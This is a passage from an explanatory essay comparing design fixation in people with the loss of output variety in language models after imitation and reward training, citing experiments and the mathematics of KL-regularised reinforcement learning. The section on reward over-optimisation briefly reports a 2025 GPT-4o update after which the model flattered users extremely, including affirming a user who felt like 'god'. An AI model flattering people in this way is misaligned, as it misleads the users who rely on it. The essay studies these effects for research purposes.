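# Design Fixation in People and Loss of Diversity in Reward-Trained Models

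## What design fixation, reward over-optimisation and mode collapse are

Design fixation is a designer's unintended adherence to an example or an earlier idea, which limits the solutions she considers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a tendency that looks similar from the outside. Developers train them to raise a reward, a number that stands for how good an output is, and after that training a model's answers to the same request come out more alike. Does feedback that points at a goal narrow what people design, in the way that reward training narrows what a model produces? And if it does, is the cause the same? (Narrowing means any fall in variety, in people or in models, whatever brings it about.)

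A designer in an online contest for a bakery's logo might draw an ear of wheat in a circle and get four stars out of five from the client. Her next entries might put the wheat in a square, then double the ear, then thicken the line, but never try a bread knife or plain lettering. *Creativity Under Fire*, Gross's economic study of commercial logo contests, treats this as a choice between tweaking earlier work and producing "original, untested ideas". Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a lighthouse story sixteen times, each time in a fresh conversation, might get different names and weather but find the same lonely keeper and the same rescue at dawn in most of the stories.

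Both seem stuck, but the designer remembers her four stars and may have sensibly decided to stay near them, while the chatbot has no record of the other fifteen stories.

### Design fixation

Jansson and Smith established the current use of the term "design fixation" in a 1991 article, which defined it as "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits the output of conceptual design. In their experiments, students who saw a picture of a flawed solution tended to repeat its features. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) traces the idea to older work on problem solving. Maier (1931) and Duncker (1945) showed that people attached to an object's usual function fail to see other uses for it, which psychologists call functional fixedness. Luchins (1942) demonstrated the Einstellung effect, in which people who have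 solved several problems one way keep using that method even when a shorter one is available.

Designers had complained of fixation before 1991. Crilly (2019), in *Methodological diversity and theoretical integration*, cites a 1966 engineering textbook on the importance of "breaking mental set" and a 1971 warning by Rittel about the designer's fixation on "a pet idea". Those writers had working designers in mind, but most research since 1991 has been done in the laboratory with students. They work alone for perhaps an hour or less, and researchers then count and classify their sketches. Most of what is known about fixation therefore concerns the early ideas of novices, although Jansson and Smith did run a fourth study with professionals, which later authors seldom mention.

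Some definitions of fixation require it to do harm, but Crilly and Cardoso's requires only that an unconscious bias from experience, knowledge or assumptions restricts which possible designs are explored. Neither kind of definition mentions reward. Because Crilly and Cardoso require the bias to be unconscious, a logo designer who deliberately stays close to her four-star entry is not fixated, though her entries may look just like those of a designer who cannot think of anything else. To tell the two apart, Jansson and Smith chose examples with features that broke the brief, reasoning that nobody would copy those features deliberately.

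### How a language model comes to have a reward

Developers build a language model in stages, and the first two involve no reward.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. These probabilities form its policy, which is the rule, or probability distribution, by which a model or a person chooses what to produce. Because the model draws each token,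 the same request can produce many different answers.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers token by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly by human writers. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them from other models. Tülu 3 answers the question about 2006 in two sentences and stops.

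The next stage is preference tuning, which uses judgments of which of two answers is better. In the classic method, a second model, called the reward model, is trained to predict those judgments and gives each answer a single score. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, without a separate reward model. Both methods train the model on the judges' preferences, so if the judges have a typicality bias, meaning they prefer familiar outputs to equally good unfamiliar ones, the model can acquire it.

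During this stage, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model differs from the reference model, which is the model as it was before reward training. This is called the KL penalty, and its weight is written β. Lambert explains that a large β keeps the model close to the reference model, while a small β leaves it freer to raise the reward.

In the newest stage, the learned score is replaced by a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. Tülu 3's training used such checks on only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1's training centred on them, and several 2026 models go further. DeepSeek V4, for example, draws on more than ten specialist models, which its developers merge into one by further training. A current model has therefore often gone through imitation and reward several times, and one cannot tell from its finished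 outputs which stage narrowed them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could separate the stages in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, had released a version from the end of each stage.

### Three problems that can occur separately

Design fixation can occur without a reward. For example, an architecture student might see a photograph of a library with a central atrium before she starts work, then include an atrium in all six of her sketches, even though nobody has scored any of them.

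Mode collapse occurs when a trained model concentrates on a few of the many acceptable answers. A model that always answers 56 when asked for seven times eight has not collapsed, because that question has only one acceptable answer. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, also applies the term to image generators, with "the Midjourney look" as an example.

Mode collapse can happen even as the quality of individual outputs improves. Karouzos and colleagues had successive versions of Olmo 3 each write sixteen stories for each of 500 prompts. The base model's sixteen stories amounted to about 6.9 different ones, and those of the two fully trained versions to about 2.6. Yet another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained versions' stories in more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's. The researchers treat these verdicts as supplementary. The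 judge compared stories two at a time, so its verdicts reflect the quality of individual stories but don't account for repetition across the sixteen.

Reward over-optimisation means pushing a measured reward so far that results get worse on the real goal it stands for. Lambert describes the usual curve, in which the training reward keeps climbing while actual quality rises, peaks and declines. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model does get better at earning the reward, even on new prompts, and the problem is what the reward measures. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a synthetic setting,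 using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges.

Reward over-optimisation can occur without outputs becoming alike. A columnist whose pay depends on clicks may write increasingly misleading headlines that all differ from one another. Lambert's example from AI is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model flattered people extremely. It warmly affirmed one user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". A model that agrees with everyone can still give varied answers, because its users hold different opinions. Lambert reports no measurement of variety for that episode, so it only illustrates the possibility.

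The three can occur together, as when one trick earns a high score and then appears in every answer, so evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. An experiment in which designers copy a picture is not evidence about rewards, and a fall in quality under a reward does not show that variety has been lost.

### Measuring variety

Output diversity is how different a set of designs or answers are from one another. For text, researchers usually run each output through an embedding model, which converts it into a long list of numbers, so that outputs with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two outputs is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 0 when the lists point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated. For K outputs with lists e₁ to e_K, the mean pairwise distance is

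D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), with the sum running over every pair.

Suppose the bakery designer submits three near-copies of her wheat logo, each at a distance of 0.1 from the others, and one bread knife, 0.8 from each of them. Three of the six pairs are 0.1 apart and three are 0.8 apart, so the mean distance is 0.45. A second designer submits four logos, each 0.45 from the others. Her mean is also 0.45, though most people would say she had four ideas and the first designer had two.

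The effective number of distinct outputs measures this difference. To calculate it, we sort the outputs into ideas and raise e to the power of the Shannon entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each idea's share of the set. Four equally common ideas give exactly 4. The first designer's shares are 0.75 and 0.25, which give an entropy of 0.56 and an effective number of 1.75. The Vendi score, which Karouzos and colleagues used for the stories, doesn't require sorting the outputs into ideas. It divides the table of similarities by K and raises e to the power of the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues. The score ranges from 1 for identical outputs to K for completely unrelated ones.

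| Four logos | Mean pairwise distance | Effective number of ideas | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three near-copies and a bread knife | 0.45 | 1.75 | 2.1 |
| Four logos equally far apart | 0.45 | 4 | 2.7 |

Sets with the same effective number can have different distributions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from fifteen models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. The river accounted for 85.1% of those answers, and the rest were spread across rare alternatives. Two metaphors with similar shares could have given the same effective number. If the models can still produce the rare ideas, a different prompt may bring them out.

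Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the baseline used in Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which reported strong convergence both within single models and between different ones. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have almost nothing in common, so the same-prompt answers were bound to look similar. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Same-prompt pairs in the original data passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither study collected human answers to the same prompts, so it is unknown how much of this convergence is peculiar to models. A model's low diversity score is weak evidence of how it compares with people unless people have done the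 same task and been scored with the same measure.

Whether training reduces diversity also depends on what kind of diversity is measured. On the story prompts, one trained version of Olmo 3 used far more varied wording than the base model (0.80 against 0.23 on an index of distinct phrases), but its responses were closer to each other in meaning (a mean distance of 0.20 against 0.54).

For tasks with a right answer, diversity can be measured indirectly with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Repeating the same answer does not raise that chance, so a model gains from extra attempts only if they differ.

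All these measures are applied to a set of outputs, which can be chosen in several ways. For people, the set can be one designer's sketches or those of a whole group. If forty designers each draw six variations on a different theme, variety is low within each designer's sketches but high across designers. If each draws six quite different things but all forty draw the same six, variety is high within each designer's sketches but low across designers. For models, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes variety among the answers to one prompt from variety across prompts. A model that tells one story about dogs every time and a different one about ships every time has low variety within each prompt but high variety across the two. Different models can also converge. When Jiang and colleagues pooled the answers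 of 25 models to a query and took the 50 most similar, those came from about eight different models on average.

### The claim at stake

The claim is that optimising a single signal reduces variety in both people and models. Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues (2026) write in *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs* that feedback can lead to fixation and homogeneity in people, and that a reward can become a constraint that "collapses exploration". Testing this requires changing the signal while keeping the rest of the task the same. Nath and colleagues gave some people a goal-aligned score, which rises as a design comes closer to the stated goal, and others a goal-agnostic score, which has the same form but a direction unrelated to that goal. Comparing the two separates the effect of having any score to raise from the effect of having one that tracks the goal. In their experiment, 353 people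 designed chairs, and variety across designs did not fall under the scores, which casts doubt on the claim about people.

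## How examples narrow what designers and models produce

Most experiments on design fixation involve no score. Researchers show an example solution to some designers and not to others, so if the two groups draw different designs, the example is the likely cause. The nearest counterpart in a language model's training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples.

### Copying a flawed design

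Jansson and Smith ran three studies in which students designed a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable, spill-proof coffee cup. Some students received only the written brief, while others also received a picture of a solution that broke it. For example, the measuring cup had to measure any amount, but the one in the picture measured only in fixed steps. The coffee cup in the picture had a straw and a mouthpiece, although the brief ruled out both, as worded in *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, an entry in an online catalogue of design problems. Crilly reports that students copied from the picture even when they were told to avoid particular features. The groups were small, with 31 students in the measuring-cup study and 13 engineers in a study of professionals, according to 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), an anonymous outline of the 1991 article.

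A later experiment with the same tasks and faults gives a rough idea of how much people copy. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods*, had twelve teams of four master's students work on the tasks in 20-minute sessions. In the first session, the teams drew 86 designs, which contained 76 of the listed features. After a lecture on fixation, they drew 89 designs, which contained 48. No team worked without an example, so some of the features might have appeared anyway. The teams also counted the features themselves, and the lecture always came after the first session, so practice might explain some of the drop.

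Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993) report in *Fixation Effects* that early attempts to replicate the original result largely failed. In their own experiment, the original picture clearly affected designers from the original discipline but not those from other disciplines, and a second picture affected no one. They discuss whether an example causes fixation only if it uses principles taught in the designer's own discipline. If so, people with no design training should hardly fixate.

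Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, tested that prediction on 89 undergraduates who were not designers, using the bicycle rack and the coffee cup. Those who saw the flawed example fixated on it, even though the researchers had described its problematic elements to them. The fixation disappeared in another group, which saw the same example but was told not to reproduce those elements. Chrysikou and Weisberg, in *Following the wrong footsteps*, later got similar results from 60 people who did not have to think aloud as they worked. An instruction that had failed in 1991 therefore worked in these studies, with two of the same tasks. Conflicts like this are common in the field. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review focused on 25 such experiments, found that their methods and results varied greatly.

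### Telling designers not to copy

The largest test of such instructions is by Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly, in *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*. They asked 303 first-year engineering students at Cambridge for ways to spare a growing person a series of ever-larger bicycles. The students had three minutes to read and think, then ten to draw. A baseline group of 28 saw no example. The rest saw a drawing of either a modular bicycle, with parts that swap, or a telescopic one, with parts that extend. Most of these drawings came with an instruction, which ranged from a strict ban on using the example's features to a strict requirement to use them. These are the results for the modular bicycle:

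| Group | Ideas per person | Ideas that were bicycles | Ideas with the example's parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 2.39 | 60% | 12% |
| Example, copying forbidden | 1.50 | 85% | 8% |
| Example, copying discouraged | 1.30 | 89% | 21% |
| Example, no instruction | 1.48 | 90% | 11% |
| Example, copying encouraged | 1.41 | 95% | 44% |
| Example, copying required | 1.54 | 84% | 57% |

Whatever instruction they were given, students who saw the drawing had fewer ideas, and nearly all of their ideas were bicycles. The 28 students without an example produced 27 ideas that were not bicycles, while no group with the example produced more than seven. The instructions affected only how often students copied particular parts of the drawing, and every change was an increase.

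There was little copying for discouragement to reduce here, because students who saw the bicycle without any instruction used its parts no more often than students who had never seen it. There was more room for a reduction with the telescopic bicycle, whose parts appeared in 36% of the baseline group's ideas. But students under the strict ban still used those parts in 64% of their ideas, about as often as students who had to use them. The planned comparisons found no reliable effect of discouragement in either half of the study.

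Two details of the set-up may have exaggerated the drawing's effect. The caption said the drawing showed how to present ideas, which some students may have taken as a hint that the answer should be a bicycle. The baseline group also described many ideas in words alone, which is quicker than sketching and probably suits ideas that are hard to draw, such as a rental scheme.

### When an example helps

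Seeing an example can make people's ideas better but less varied. In *Fixation or inspiration?*, a meta-analysis of 43 design studies, Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) found that people who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories, but their ideas were more novel. The benefits for novelty and quality were larger when the examples were fewer and less common, and a single uncommon example helped most. Sio and colleagues suggest that such an example leads people to search one remote part of the problem in depth instead of moving between different parts. For instance, a designer who has just seen a very odd bicycle might draw four similar bicycles that few other people would think of.

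They also found that quality was higher where people copied more. This is only a correlation, and whether copying helps depends largely on the example. Copying a sound design is often sensible, unlike copying one of Jansson and Smith's flawed designs.

Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, likewise distinguish two types of example. A restrictive example develops a design in a familiar way, while an expansive one adds something original to it. As Howard and colleagues summarise the experiment, people who saw an expansive example had more original ideas than people who saw none, and people who saw a restrictive example had fewer and less creative ideas.

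### Why people stay near what they have seen

The usual explanation is that a recently seen feature comes to mind first. Smith and colleagues argued for this in 1993 after experiments in which people invented toys and imaginary creatures. They told some participants that the examples they had seen restricted people's creativity and that their own ideas should be different, but these participants copied as much as those who got no such instruction. The researchers concluded that people conform because they cannot forget the examples. An example that is active in memory makes alternatives harder to recall.

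Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, doubt this account because experimenters choose their examples more or less arbitrarily, and it is unclear why these should be easier to recall than designs the person already knows. Their alternative explanation is statistical. People begin with the ideas that come most easily and only then move on to unusual ones. If the experimenter's examples are among those easy ideas, a designer who sees them has fewer easy ideas left to contribute. In an earlier experiment of theirs, participants who saw examples at the outset covered fewer categories of ideas than those who saw them after twenty minutes of work.

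Perttula and Liikkanen also point out that a designer may deliberately reuse part of an example because it works and lets her concentrate on the rest of the design. This explanation seems reasonable when the copied part is sound, but it explains a copied fault only if she didn't notice the fault.

If examples block other ideas, people should produce more of what they saw. If examples make ideas seem already taken, people should produce less of it. Vasconcelos and colleagues found both. Students who saw a bicycle proposed a higher proportion of bicycles, but those who saw a telescopic bicycle proposed fewer telescopic designs and more modular ones than those who saw a modular bicycle. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it needs to be tested in a new study. The drawing may have led students to propose the same kind of object while making its particular mechanism seem already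 taken.

### What imitation does to a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for each token in an example is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave that token, and training lowers the average loss. Suppose nine in ten examples answer a request with a rescue story and one in ten with a ghost story. The average loss is lowest when the model gives the two stories probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The loss does not measure how good either story is, so a model that learns its examples well picks up both their variety and their faults.

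Karouzos and colleagues measured the effect on 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with about 7 billion parameters. Every version produced 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, school mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. They then calculated the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers to the same prompt.

The versions come from three lines of training that start from the same base model. The Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, imitated about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models, which answer directly, started from the Think model after its imitation stage, then imitated about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through preference tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can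 check. The RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line of training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

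Imitation seems to reduce variety much more than reward does, partly because reinforcement learning had not changed the RL-Zero models much. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model gave the right answer on 56% of single attempts, the RL-Zero models on 50% to 61%, and the finished Think model on 93%. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. None of them had received a reward for storytelling. The RL-Zero results are therefore weak evidence that reward preserves variety in a model that it substantially improves.

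Reward can also narrow a model sharply on a single task. On GSM8K, the Instruct models lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's during reinforcement learning, the largest loss at any stage other than imitation. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the check on answers, which concentrated probability on the most common correct method. The Think models became slightly more varied during reinforcement learning on most tasks. The researchers suggest that imitation had already left them with almost no diversity to lose.

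The 38% loss for Instruct is a net figure because that line went through imitation twice. The first round, on examples from two teachers, cut diversity heavily, and the second, on broader examples, restored a median of 40% of what was lost. The researchers credit the wider range of sources, though they acknowledge that the recovery also reflects the effects of retraining a collapsed model. They did not vary the number of teachers while keeping everything else the same. The gain did not last, as preference tuning then cut the Instruct line's diversity by 23%, leaving it slightly less varied than Think.

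Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether the Think models gave uniform answers because they reason first. They made the models skip this reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of each answer. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but variety did not recover, except for a small increase in stories. This suggests that training had built the narrowing into the models' weights.

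### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. A model that gives eight correct answers and eight different wrong ones looks more varied than a model that gives sixteen correct answers, but the wrong answers add no useful variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both for all sixteen outputs and for the correct outputs alone. If training had only removed errors, the correct outputs would be as varied as before.

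On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions about format, 83% of the drop in diversity persisted among correct outputs. The share was 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks, 38% on MBPP (a set of short programming problems), and under 10% on HumanEval. The figures for code may understate the loss, because two programs can have similar text and different structures. Correct programs from the Think models were noticeably more alike in structure than those from the base model.

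As a result, extra attempts help the trained models less. On GSM8K, taking the most frequent of sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24% and the Think model's by 0.4%. Much of that gap exists because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. A set of algebra problems allowed a fairer comparison, because an RL-Zero model and a Think model that skipped its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15% from voting, compared with 7% for the Think model.

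### Examples that widen a model's answers

If a model takes on the variety of its examples, varied examples should make a uniform model more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this against a target, the collection of answers from which the training examples come. They measure uniformity by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If p(a) is the probability of answer a, then

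C = Σ p(a)²

and the collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the target's. R is 1 when the two match, above 1 when the model is too uniform and below 1 when it is too varied. Suppose that people answer a survey question "yes" and "no" equally often, so that C is 0.5. A model that answers "yes" 90% of the time has a C of 0.82 and an R of 1.64.

They show that for models trained on a limited sample, the expected ratio is

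E[R] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(target)

The variance measures how much models trained on different samples disagree, and the bias is the difference between their average and the target. Neither can be negative, so both push towards uniformity. The alignment term reflects whether the model's errors fall on the target's common answers. If the model gives those answers too little probability and spreads the rest widely, the term is negative. It can then outweigh the other two and leave the model too varied, so imitation has no built-in tendency to reduce variety.

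Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the mismatch:

|C(target) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

The KL divergence on the right is the average extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the target's. If the divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1, so a model that imitates its target almost perfectly must be about as varied as the target.

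They then fine-tuned four small language models on answers to three large social surveys. Before training, three of the four were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey data, all four had ratios close to 1 on all three surveys. On human-written solutions to programming problems, they measured the similarity of programs rather than exact matches. The ratios there ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before training, and training moved both the high and low ones towards 1.

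This fits the Olmo 3 results if the two teacher models' answers had little variety to begin with. The Think models would then have lost variety because they learned to imitate those answers closely. If so, a developer who wants varied output would need varied examples, and would still have to keep preference tuning from undoing their effect.

### How closely the two resemble each other

Design fixation in the strict sense looks more like imitation training than reward training. In both fixation and imitation training, the narrowness comes from the examples and nobody scores the result. The best evidence for this is that designers copy the examples' faults. Fine-tuning also passes on faults, because its loss depends only on how well the model predicts the example. A reward for not spilling would penalize leaky cups, so designers or models that pursued it should stop producing them, unless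 the scoring failed to detect leaks.

The difference in scale is a serious problem for the comparison. The Cambridge students had one drawing for thirteen minutes, and nothing suggests that it changed how they would design a bicycle a year later. The Think models were trained on more than two million examples, which permanently changed their weights. A single example in a model's prompt would be a better match for the drawing, because it affects the answer without changing the weights. Neither Karouzos and colleagues nor Skobelev and colleagues tested that.

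A designer's education, in which she sees accepted solutions for years, might be a better human counterpart to fine-tuning. Purcell and colleagues found an effect only on designers from one discipline, as one would expect if education and the picture work together. But Chrysikou and Weisberg produced fixation in people with no design education, so a picture can evidently be enough by itself.

People can also react against an example, as the students who avoided telescopic designs may have done. A designer can recognise a drawing as somebody else's idea and decide to do something different, even if she often fails. Fine-tuning a model on telescopic bicycles would make it more likely to produce them, since nothing in the fine-tuning loss pushes the model away from its examples.

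The evidence from people and models agrees when the measurements are comparable. A model's sixteen answers are independent, so their closest human equivalent is a pool of ideas from different people who all saw the same example. In the modular-bicycle study, ideas other than bicycles made up 40% of the pool without an example and about 11% with one. The example made different people's ideas more alike, much as a shared set of examples does with a model's separate answers.

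But copying examples cannot explain all of the narrowing in models. The Instruct line lost more diversity during preference tuning, and it also lost more on GSM8K when a program rewarded correct answers.

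## How maximising a reward narrows what a model produces

Kirk and colleagues made an early measurement of how much variety a model loses when reinforcement learning follows imitation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitation (supervised fine-tuning) and then by reinforcement learning with a reward model. After each stage, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much closer to each other in wording and meaning after reinforcement learning. A third measure, which counts how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another, hardly differed between the two stages.

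The researchers also used the reward model without any further training, by drawing 16 summaries from the imitation-trained model and keeping the one with the highest score. Across different posts, summaries picked this way were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the imitation-trained model's ordinary ones, while the reward-trained model's were slightly less varied. Both methods used the same reward model, so its scores alone cannot explain the loss of variety across posts.

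Kirk and colleagues then increased β, the weight of the KL penalty. They hoped to trade some quality for variety, but both went down.

### The best policy under a reward and a penalty

Suppose training worked perfectly and found the policy with the highest possible reward after the penalty. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model, and R(y) the reward. Training then maximises

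J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. To find the maximum, define a new policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives R(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting that in place of R(y) in the objective gives

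J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)]

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The unique best policy is therefore π*.

For example, suppose a question has three right answers, A, B and C, and one wrong answer, D. The table shows the reference probabilities and the best policy under two sets of rewards, with β set to 0.1.

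| Answer | Reference model | Right answers score 1, D scores 0 | The same, but A scores 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| B (right) | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| C (right) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| D (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Effective number of answers | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

When all the right answers score 1, the probability of each relative to D rises by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. D almost disappears, while A, B and C keep their 4:2:1 ratio. The effective number falls from 3.6 to 2.6 only because D is lost, since the right answers alone had an effective number of 2.6 before training too.

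The fall from 2.6 to 1.4 does involve good answers. A's extra 0.2 multiplies its probability relative to B and C by e², or about 7.4. A program that marks answers right or wrong would never award that extra 0.2, but a learned reward model gives graded scores and rarely gives two good answers exactly the same one. The extra has the same effect on the policy whether it reflects real merit or only a judge's typicality bias.

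### How a small difference in reward becomes a large one

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to argue that much of the lost diversity comes from the objective itself. Their main tool is the ratio between two answers under the best policy. Z cancels out, which leaves

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β

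If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities after training grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. When β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, an answer that scores 0.1 more than another becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely. Even with perfect training and unlimited data and computing power, such a model would give essentially one answer.

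If the rewards are equal, the second term, which contains β, disappears. Weakening the penalty then doesn't make a rare correct answer any more likely relative to a common one. A model that starts by giving one correct proof 999 times for every time it gives another should end up with the same ratio.

When a rarer answer has the higher reward, β determines which answer becomes more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a common answer with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one with a reward of 1, and calculated that the two would be equally likely at a β of about 0.13. In the simulation, the common answer was more likely at a β of 0.15, and the rare one was more likely at 0.10.

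This may help explain the puzzling result of Kirk and colleagues, who offer no explanation themselves. If reward training has raised the probability of an answer that the reference model seldom gave, a somewhat larger β can push the policy back towards the common answer and make it less varied. This can hold only over part of the range of β, because a large enough β must return the policy to the reference model, which was the more varied of the two in their case.

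*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves from the same formula that π* gives every answer some probability as long as the reference model does. The proof is correct, but that probability can be far too small to matter, so the proof doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the penalty prevents mode collapse. In the table's middle column, D keeps a probability of about 1 in 50,000. With A at 1.2 and β at 0.001, B and C would also keep some probability, but so little that nobody would ever see them.

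### Whether a different penalty would help

The penalty above is a reverse KL penalty because it averages over the trained model's answers. A forward KL penalty averages over the reference model's answers instead. Researchers commonly describe reverse KL as "mode seeking", meaning that the trained model settles on a few likely answers, and forward KL as "mass covering".

GX-Chen and colleagues accept this description for simple models that cannot match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to represent many peaks, so they think the description doesn't apply to it. They also derive the best policy under a forward penalty. It has a different shape, but answers with equal rewards still keep their reference ratio. With the rewards in the table's last column and the same β, A would get 0.85 instead of 0.91, so changing the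 penalty makes little difference in this case.

Other researchers blame the reverse KL divergence. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the choice of divergence a neglected key to preventing the collapse in diversity. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's output on some likely regions of its target distribution and misses others. They start instead from an explicit target that removes wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the right ones.

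In the example, that target is the 4:2:1 split, which is almost exactly what the ordinary objective gives when right answers score the same. Kruszewski and colleagues would accept this split, while GX-Chen and colleagues want all good answers to be about equally likely. Which is better depends on the use. If people phrase a reply one way four times as often as another, there may be no reason to make the two equally likely. But a chemist searching for new drugs would gain little from seeing the most familiar molecule again.

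### When training misses the best policy

GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the formula is only part of the explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output a 1 or a 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. The best policy keeps whatever ratio the model had at the start. Yet across a range of values of β, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the untrained model was more likely to output. Some settled on 2, and no value of β can explain that when the rewards are equal.

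Chance probably played a part, because a model can only be rewarded for answers it produces. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this selection bias in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. They prove that right answers are more likely to gain probability if they were more likely under the starting model. In the example, a set of sixteen samples from the reference model would not include A about 3 times in 10,000, and would not include C nearly one time in five. If C never turns up, training treats it like a wrong answer, and it disappears along with D.

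### How a common answer gets further ahead

The gap in probability between two right answers can grow even without bad luck in sampling. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse a simplified learner that chooses from a fixed list of answers and has no KL penalty. Each answer has an adjustable number z, and its probability p is proportional to eᶻ. The learner changes these numbers in tiny steps, always in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

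Answer i's number then changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. The factor pᵢ is there because the learner tries each answer in proportion to its probability, so a common answer gets more updates than a rare one. The log of the ratio between two answers is the difference between their numbers, so

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

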